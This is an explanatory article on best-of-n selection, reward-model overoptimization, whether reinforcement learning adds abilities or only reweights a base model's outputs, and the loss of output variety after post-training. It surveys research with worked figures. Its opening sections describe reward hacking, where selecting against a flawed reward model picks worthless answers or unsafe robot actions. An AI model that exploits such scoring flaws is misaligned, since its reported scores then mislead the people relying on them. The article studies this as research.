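Quality peaks at four samples, and by 16 it is below that of a single unselected answer, even though the score has kept rising. The chance that at least one of n answers comes from the worthless 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 19 per cent for four samples and 56 per cent for 16. Whenever the samples include a worthless answer, one is selected, so rare flaws that hardly matter in ordinary use can appear in most of the selected answers.

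Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting human judgements on that scale would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then selected answers with a small model and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

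The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n results followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the average unselected answer scores 0. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to 0 at d = α/β. The second distance is twice the first, so the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks at 25 samples, for example, the formula has the whole gain disappear at about 23,000.

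Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The curve still fit, which is better evidence for it than a fit to the data used to choose it. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't move the peak much, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

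They attribute the decline to the reward model's scores, which stop making sense outside its training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and selection then picks answers that are far too long. The gold model also has flaws that the experiment can't detect, so a person's real preferences could diverge from the small model's scores sooner than the gold model's scores do.

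More training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the experiment with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest gain in gold score rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The 500-fold increase in comparisons raises that square root by only 40 per cent.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how quality varies with the score. The paper calls an eventual fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but the theorem doesn't establish that. It does imply that a developer who finds a peak won't find a higher one at larger n.

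### Softening the choice

One remedy, proposed in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), is to draw n samples and pick one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), instead of always taking the top score. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary sample, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. For a fixed λ, drawing more samples brings the output distribution closer to the model's distribution reweighted by e^(λ × score), so the preference for high scores levels off.

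In the example with the worthless 5 per cent, soft selection at λ = 4.5 from a very large number of samples gives an average quality of 0.59. Hard selection gives a slightly higher 0.62 at its best, with four samples, but its average quality would be close to zero with a large number.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers that a small model wrote to a single prompt, using scores they had deliberately made wrong at the top. When only the top 5 per cent of scores were wrong, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples upward. With 50 samples, ordinary best-of-n picks an answer from that top 5 per cent 92 per cent of the time.

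They also propose keeping the best of n samples, where n is one plus a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution. This stays within 0.007 nats of exponential reweighting and has one setting to tune instead of two. For each method, their program finds the setting at which true quality peaks. This requires true scores for a set of answers, at least once, from people or from a better but more expensive judge. If selecting by the reward model only lowers true quality, the best setting is λ = 0, which switches selection off.

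The results on harder tasks are mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Moderate settings raised that figure by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls soft selection a modest remedy.

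Changing the score may work better than softening the choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. When the score instead counted options of uncertain value for less, a principle from reinforcement learning called pessimism, accuracy kept rising with more samples.

### When a person does the choosing

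A person who reads n outputs and keeps the favourite is also running best-of-n, with their own taste as the score. Whatever rule they follow, no text can become more than n times as probable, because a text can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. The choice therefore adds at most log₂ n bits, or 4 bits for 16 outputs.

The average is lower. Choosing the best of 16 samples by a consistent ranking of all possible texts adds 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Choosing one blindly adds nothing, because a random one of 16 samples has the same distribution as a single sample. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate" until an answer pleases them is doing rejection sampling, which adds 3 bits if one answer in eight is good enough.

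The effects of repeated choices add up. A writer using an interface like Loom might choose one of four continuations at each of 20 points in a story. Each choice contributes up to 2 bits, for up to 40 bits in total, and the writer reads only 80 short passages. To reach the same limit by choosing among finished stories, the writer would need 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion. Programs also benefit from repeated choices. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing after each block of text, instead of only at the end, generally gives similar results with a tenth as many samples. However, the person or program has to judge each block without knowing how the text will end.

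Editing can add more information than choosing. If a writer types a word that the model gave a probability of one in 1,000, that word adds about 10 bits, the most that picking one of 1,000 continuations can add.

Forty bits is small compared with the roughly 2,000 bits of surprisal in a 1,000-token story at 2 bits per token, so nearly all the wording still comes from the model's random draws. But the number of bits doesn't show how much a choice matters to the plot. In the story of the princess at the door, the visitor was a messenger in 60 per cent of continuations and a soldier in the rest. Choosing a messenger settles who is outside but adds only 0.74 bits.

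A reader who sees one striking output, such as a published transcript, can't tell from the text alone whether it was the first sample or the best of a thousand.

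## Does fine-tuning add abilities or reweight existing continuations?

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so a program has to draw n samples for every answer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further and changes its network, so a single sample already comes from the shifted distribution. A fine-tuned model may regularly solve problems that its base model almost never solved. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned something new or only gives more probability to solutions that the base model could already write.

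### The best distribution for a given reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise the average reward of its rollouts. Developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a constant β that sets the penalty's strength. If p(x) is the base model's probability for a history x, q(x) the trained model's probability and r(x) the reward, training tries to maximise

objective = Σ q(x) r(x) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

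The distribution with the highest objective multiplies each history's base probability by e^(r(x)/β) and rescales.

q*(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) over all histories

To see why no other distribution does better, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β ln(q*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z. After substituting this into the objective, the terms with ln p cancel and leave

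objective = β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*. This is exponential reweighting with c = 1/β.

In the toy model of two-token texts, suppose histories ending in *x* earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β = 0.72, e^(1/β) is about 4.

| History | Base model | Factor | Product | Optimum |
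|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.343 |
| ay | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.064 |
| az | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.064 |
| bx | 0.36 | 4 | 1.44 | 0.514 |
| by | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.014 |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.80, gives the last column. The chance of a text ending in *x* rises from 60 to 86 per cent. *ax* and *bx* keep their ratio of two to three because the reward multiplies both by the same factor. As with rejection sampling, the first token's probabilities also change, and that of *a* falls from 0.6 to 0.47.

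The penalty is what preserves the ratio. The next table compares the optimum with three other distributions.

| Distribution | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Objective at β = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Optimum | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.743 |
| Rejection sampling (*ax* 0.4, *bx* 0.6) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.632 |
| Always *bx* | 1 | 1.02 | 0.263 |

A model that always writes *bx* scores lower on the objective than the untrained model. Without the penalty, that model, a model that always writes *ax*, and rejection sampling would all get a perfect reward of 1. The reward alone therefore does not favor keeping more than one kind of successful text.

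### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

A Bayesian update starts from a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results into a posterior. The formula for q* has the same form, with the base model as the prior. In the toy model, the reward acts like evidence that is four times as likely when the text ends in *x* as when it doesn't.

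Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that training with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference. In this method, a program searches among the distributions it can represent for the one closest to a posterior it can't compute exactly. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also rewrites the objective as a KL divergence from q*. The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that reinforcement learning is not a good formal framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

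*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains β in these terms. A very weak penalty amounts to updating as if the evidence were certain, while a strong penalty makes the update modest. The paper also warns that the mathematical result concerns the limit of training and is "only suggestive of in-practice behavior". It cites Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, in which, at the same divergence, a KL penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score. The penalty therefore did little more than stopping training early would have.

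### Why real training misses the optimum

The formula assumes that the reward of every history is known and that training can set each history's probability separately. In practice, rewards are computed only for the rollouts sampled during training, often eight per problem at each step. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight rollouts fail 99.2 per cent of the time.

GRPO, a widely used training method, compares the rewards within each group of rollouts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Takes 8 Tokens* that a group in which every rollout fails has no reward differences and gives little or no signal. The optimal policy would multiply the probability of the rare correct solution on such a problem, but training hardly ever samples that solution.

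A network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes one solution more probable changes the probabilities on other problems too, either up or down. The formula for the optimum does not include these side effects.

Many developers also use a very weak penalty or none. At β = 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies a text's weight by e^1000, so the optimum is practically the same as rejection sampling, and the base model affects only the relative probabilities of successful texts.

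### Fine-tuning on selected samples

Instead of using reinforcement learning, developers can draw rollouts, keep the accepted ones and fine-tune the model on them with ordinary next-token prediction. The average penalty in this training equals the entropy of the distribution behind the examples plus the KL divergence of that distribution from the model, so it is lowest when the model matches that distribution. In the toy model, fine-tuning on accepted texts therefore moves the probabilities toward 0.4 for *ax* and 0.6 for *bx*. Fine-tuning on the best of n samples moves the model toward the best-of-n distribution, so that a user then needs only one sample per answer.

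This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in reinforcement learning. A model that always wrote *bx* would give zero probability to the *ax* texts among its training examples, so its penalty would be infinite. Fine-tuning on accepted samples thus discourages a model from dropping any kind of successful text that the samples include.

Repeating the process with the same checker changes nothing once a model writes only accepted texts. With best-of-n, every round moves the target further, because the best of four samples from a best-of-4 distribution has the same distribution as the best of 16 original samples. In the example of the reward model that overrates a worthless 5 per cent of answers, one round of best-of-4 gives the highest quality in the table, but a second round would make the answers worse than the original model's.

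Selection also skews the training data towards problems that the model already solves often. With 16 attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves half the time provides eight accepted examples on average, while one that it solves 1 per cent of the time provides 0.16.

The examples can also come from a different source, such as a stronger model, in which case the method is called distillation. The trained model then learns to match the stronger model's distribution, and it can learn steps that it would hardly ever have written itself. Copying can also reduce variety. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a search agent on 200 model transcripts built from annotated answers, then tested it on 100 questions that need two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each. The fine-tuned agent solved three questions that it had not solved before, but no longer solved seven that it had. It tried an average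 of 15 different sequences of searches per question, down from 40.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning for a search agent based on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. One version was trained by reinforcement learning on two kinds of task. The other was fine-tuned on 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt from agents that had each specialised in one of those kinds. Combining several parallel attempts raised the fine-tuned version's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the kinds of task it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on others. It improved the reinforcement learning version's scores on both.

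### Evidence that reinforcement learning only reweights

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. With 32-billion-parameter models on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

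Yue and colleagues also followed one training run, in which pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. This can happen if training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of its attempts and another in 3 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.1 per cent. Average pass@1 then rises from 16.5 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 61 per cent.

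The fall also shows that training did not reach the optimum. If the base model solves a problem with probability P, the optimum solves it with probability mP/(1 − P + mP), where m is e^(1/β). This is always higher than P, so at the optimum pass@k on the training problems could not fall at any k. Like some earlier developers, Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty. When they added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, so this weak penalty didn't prevent the loss.

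The researchers tested two simple explanations for the base model's higher pass@k. One was that the base model had guessed its correct answers, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school word problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The other explanation was that training had only made the model's outputs less random. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

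Their claim that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions rests partly on *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token in nats. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two competition problems. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own more typical answers.

Two problems are a small sample. An average over all tokens can also hide the few that matter. Suppose the trained model writes 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives three of them a probability of one in 1,000 each. Those three tokens add 21 nats of surprisal, or 0.02 per token, which raises the perplexity by about 2 per cent. But the base model would sample all three only once in a billion attempts.

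There is some evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes on a small share of tokens. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared the log-probabilities Qwen3-14B assigned to 2,048 tokens of mathematical text before and after such training. Half of the total change fell on 5 per cent of the tokens, mostly where the base model had been uncertain.

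Verma also found a crossing like Yue and colleagues' with these two models. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so at pass@64 the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. A difference of one problem is not evidence of a loss, because a model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average will fail all 64 attempts 37 per cent of the time. Verma puts more weight on the trained model's failure to solve any of the ten problems that the base model missed. But if training had made a tenth of such problems solvable, a test with ten of them would still show no gain 35 per cent of the time. Verma calls the result decisive for his setup but not a general theorem.

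If reinforcement learning only favoured the base model's more probable texts, sharpening the base model without training should work as well. Karan and Du's sampler came close to a trained model on MATH500, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found trained models about 5 to 14 points ahead of it across four combinations of model and test. Training with a checker can also favour correct solutions that were improbable under the base model, so this gap doesn't show that the trained models had new abilities.

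### Evidence that it extends the base model

Zhai and colleagues trained their agent with reinforcement learning on the same 200 problems they had used for fine-tuning. On the questions with two linked searches, the trained agent scored 33.5 per cent at one attempt, against 36.3 per cent for the base agent. It overtook the base agent at about four attempts and led by 81 to 77 per cent at 64. Yue and colleagues' tests showed the opposite, with the base model overtaking the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent can do.

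The lead at 64 attempts comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same agent gained three and lost three, so changes of this size occur without any real improvement. The evidence is stronger when the questions with two independent searches are added, where the agent also gained five and lost one. A split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

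Even if the trained agent's lead at 64 attempts is real, it need not come from a new ability. The trained agent tried 45.5 different sequences of searches per question, and the base agent tried 40.1. More varied attempts can lower pass@1 and raise pass@64, just as a higher temperature worked better for Codex when it had 100 attempts. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the base agent already had.

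Databricks reports a larger gain for a version of KARL that it trained to write biomedical reports. It measured *max@k*, the best score among k attempts, averaged over tasks. After three rounds of training, the agent's max@2 was higher than the base model's max@16. *KARL* describes this as solving in two attempts problems that the base model can't solve in sixteen. The averages don't show that for any particular problem, since the reports receive graded scores and the trained agent could have written somewhat better reports on every task. Sixteen attempts may also be too few to show that training added an ability, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

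Databricks also sorted the training questions for another version of the agent by how often the base model solved each one in 16 attempts. After training, the agent solved 37.2 per cent of the never-solved questions at least once, and no question that the base model had always solved became unsolved. The program had removed both groups before training, so the agent must have applied what it learned from other questions. However, the base model would probably have solved some of the never-solved questions with more attempts, since a question that it solves 3 per cent of the time goes unsolved in 61 per cent of sets of 16 attempts.

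Several 2026 papers report gains with methods designed to explore more widely.

- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered average pass@256. Training with a curriculum based on the limits of what the model could solve raised it on nearly every combination of model and test.
- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested a recipe of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on 100 hard olympiad problems, with 32 attempts at each. The final model solved 29 problems that the base model had not solved and lost five. Compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, it gained 24 and lost nine.
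- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three competition problems that only the model trained with its own method solved. The base model gave the 15 correct solutions a high perplexity, unlike the solutions in Yue and colleagues' test.

These gains are harder to attribute to chance than Zhai and colleagues', particularly the 29 to 5. The gains also suggest that the losses in Yue and colleagues' tests come from particular training methods rather than from a general limit of reinforcement learning. But a rise in pass@k doesn't have to come from the reward, since it also rose when Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned a model towards its own power distribution, with no information about which answers were correct. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning revealed abilities the model already had.

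### Problems the base model never solved

MATH-Beyond, the test by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, is meant to measure new abilities directly. For each base model, it lists problems that the model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The trained model then gets 1,024 attempts at each one, and the share it solves is its *expansion rate*.

| Base model | Further training | Problems unsolved by the base model | Expansion rate |
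|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 115 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning (Nemotron, version 1) | 115 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning (Nemotron, version 2) | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | Reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation from a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
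| Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation from a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

The researchers suggest that Skywork-OR1 did better than the other models trained by reinforcement learning because its developers used a higher temperature and controlled its entropy, which left more room to explore. The much higher rates for distillation show that small models can learn to solve many of these problems, but the researchers acknowledge that these rates don't allow a fair comparison of methods. The DeepSeek models had already learned from a stronger model before their reinforcement learning began, whereas the Qwen3 models started as ordinary base models.

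The expansion rate also counts problems that the base model would have solved with more attempts. In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct eight attempts at problems it had failed to solve in four. It solved 18 per cent of them without further training.

The power law for repeated attempts gives a rough size for this effect in MATH-Beyond. If the average failure rate after k attempts falls as k to the power −b, doubling the attempts multiplies it by 2^(−b). With b = 0.2, the base model would solve 13 per cent of its unsolved problems in a second set of 1,024 attempts. Exponents from 0.08 to 0.34 would produce the whole range of expansion rates for reinforcement learning, 5.2 to 21.2 per cent, without any training. The rates for distillation would require an exponent of about 1.3 or more, so retrying is a much less likely explanation for them.

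Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users of the test to run the base model again before they train it. Subtracting the base model's second result from the trained model's would give a fairer expansion rate.

### How could anyone show that an ability is new?

A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still be able to solve it, with a success rate of one in 1,000, one in a million or one in 10³⁰. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* therefore examines which problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computation.

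Mathematically, any fine-tuned model is a reweighting of its base model, since both give every text some probability. The same is true of systems that clearly learned something, such as AlphaZero, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues contrast with language models. AlphaZero is Google DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A program that plays random legal moves can produce every game that AlphaZero plays, but nobody could find a champion's game by running it repeatedly. Whether an ability is new is a question of degree. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 90 per cent makes a model more reliable, while raising it from one in 10³⁰ to 90 per cent gives users something they could never have obtained by retrying.

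Researchers can sometimes establish that an ability was within reach without drawing millions of samples. Rejection sampling, the smallest change that guarantees a condition, has a KL divergence of −ln P, where P is the base model's chance of meeting the condition. The divergence of the trained model's correct solutions from the base model must therefore be at least −ln P, which can be rearranged to

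P ≥ e^(−KL)

To estimate this divergence, a researcher draws correct solutions from the trained model. For each one, the researcher divides its probability among the trained model's correct solutions by its probability under the base model, then takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. The estimate is the average of these logarithms. If it is 10 nats, the base model solves the problem on average at least once in about 22,000 attempts. The method needs the token probabilities of both models, so it works only for open models.

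The bound can't prove that an ability was absent. If the divergence is 100 nats, the guaranteed success rate is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, but the base model may also produce correct solutions that the trained model never writes. Estimating how rarely the base model succeeds would still require direct attempts, with a second run of it as a control.

Another test is to insert a few tokens into a base model's answer and let it continue. Wang and colleagues tried this on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed four times. After the first 50 tokens of Qwen's reasoning, they inserted eight tokens from Gemma-3-4B, a weaker model, and Qwen wrote the rest. It solved 23 per cent of the problems within eight attempts (pass@8), compared with 18 per cent without the insertion. On the additional problems, Qwen could already write most of the solution but rarely took the branch that led to it. Training that makes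 this branch more probable would raise pass@8 without teaching the model the steps that follow.

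## Do chat models still have many different continuations?

A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*, and it usually appears after post-training. How severe it looks depends on the measure of variety, because samples can be worded differently but mean the same thing.

### Measuring variety

Entropy per token measures how uncertain each draw is, not whether the finished answers differ. Suppose a model picks one of four equally likely answers with its first token and then writes 99 more tokens with certainty. The whole text has 2 bits of entropy, or 0.02 bits per token, yet the samples give four different answers. Another model might have 1 bit of entropy at every token but use all of it to choose between synonyms, so that a hundred samples all make the same point in different words. *Attributing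 Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

A program can measure how varied the wording of a set of texts is by counting distinct word sequences. To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Researchers can average it over pairs of samples from one model to measure how similar its outputs are to each other, or over pairs with one sample from each of two models to measure how alike the two models' outputs are.

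A person or a language model can also label the idea in each sample and count the distinct ideas. A plain count gives too much weight to ideas that appear only once, so researchers often report an *effective number*, which is e raised to the entropy, in nats, of the ideas' shares of the samples. Two equally common ideas have an effective number of 2. If one idea has 90 per cent of the samples and ten others have 1 per cent each, the effective number is only 1.7, although there are eleven ideas.

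### The first reports

In a 2022 post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus compared davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens in its reply a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus also rewrote parts of the reply about bugs and let the model continue from there. The text usually returned to nearly the same final sentence, and Janus called such endings *attractors*.

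Raising the temperature did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.009, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the nonsensical tokens get 89 per cent of the probability and the sensible alternatives get 3 per cent. No temperature gives the sensible alternatives more than about 6 per cent, because the nonsensical tokens together gain probability faster.

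Janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, but later learned that OpenAI hadn't used it for text-davinci-002. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The same post found that some models trained with RLHF had higher entropy than their base models.

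Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. After RLHF, the summaries of a single post were much more alike, both in their wording and in their embeddings. A third measure, based on how often outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

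The gap in variety was much smaller between summaries of different posts, so most of the loss was among responses to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts. They also strengthened the KL penalty to preserve more variety, but responses to the same prompt became even less varied.

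### Base models against their trained versions

Some tasks need variety. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers when asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models' answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, and Meta's chat version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

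When the models wrote ten numbers in one answer, the totals became much more even. But the post-trained models achieved this by avoiding repeats, and their sequences most often had none. A truly random sequence of this kind has no repeats only about once in 650 attempts. Three repeats is the most common result for a random sequence, and it was also the most common for the base models.

West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their next-move probabilities and played the move that beat the most likely one. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model's win rate was 15 points below its loss rate. For the four post-trained versions, the gap was between 21 and 50 points.

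In a small poetry contest on four topics, human judges found a base model's poem the most original every time, but never the most pleasant. If the three models had been equally original, the base model would have won all four originality contests by chance about 1 per cent of the time. The judges' overall preferences followed pleasantness more than originality, which suggests one way that training on human preferences could reduce variety.

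These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show which stage of training caused the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

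| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of variety to its supervised examples, which came from only two stronger models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some of the variety when it trained on examples from more sources. Reinforcement learning with a checker reduced variety only slightly on average when developers applied it directly to the base model. Results from one small model family can't show whether the same is true of the largest chat models.

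The measures also moved in opposite directions. On creative writing, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think used a wider range of words to tell more similar stories. A language model acting as judge still chose Think's stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

Losing variety can also be an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56 per cent of the time and Think 93 per cent, so much of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. They found that 83 per cent of the narrowing remained on a test of instructions with checkable formats, and 38 per cent on a set of short Python problems. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality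 of LLM Generated Content*, which counts only outputs above a quality threshold, as evidence that models trained on preferences keep more variety among their good answers.

### Do different models give the same answer?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much more variety a user gets by asking different models. They drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as slogans and short product descriptions, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For 79 per cent of the pairs of model and request, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

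These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, which makes them similar even if they express different ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. That share is two to three times as high, which is a real difference but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

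In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the answers showed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons, and found rivers in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original models and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The rest used many other comparisons, which were not visible in the plot. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent used rivers.

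We don't know whether people's answers are more varied than the models'. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest attempt to recover variety is to change the request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. They argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar text, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. Across 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, people tended to rate the answer with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful. This supports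 the argument, although correctness is only one part of quality, and the more probable answer may also have been clearer.

If the reward includes this preference, the optimum under a KL penalty is a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, much like Karan and Du's power distribution. Among equally good jokes, the ones the base model already produced most often become even more common.

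Zhang and colleagues report that their prompt made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did, and that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state, it mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When they instead asked for a list of states with probabilities and averaged ten lists, the averaged probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

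The model writes the probabilities in such a list as text, and they can differ completely from the probabilities the network computes. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, all five direct requests produced the same joke about a mugged coffee. That joke isn't among the five the model listed with probabilities, so the list can't describe how the model answers the direct request. The same happened with the states, where the model could write down a wide distribution but its own answers didn't follow it.

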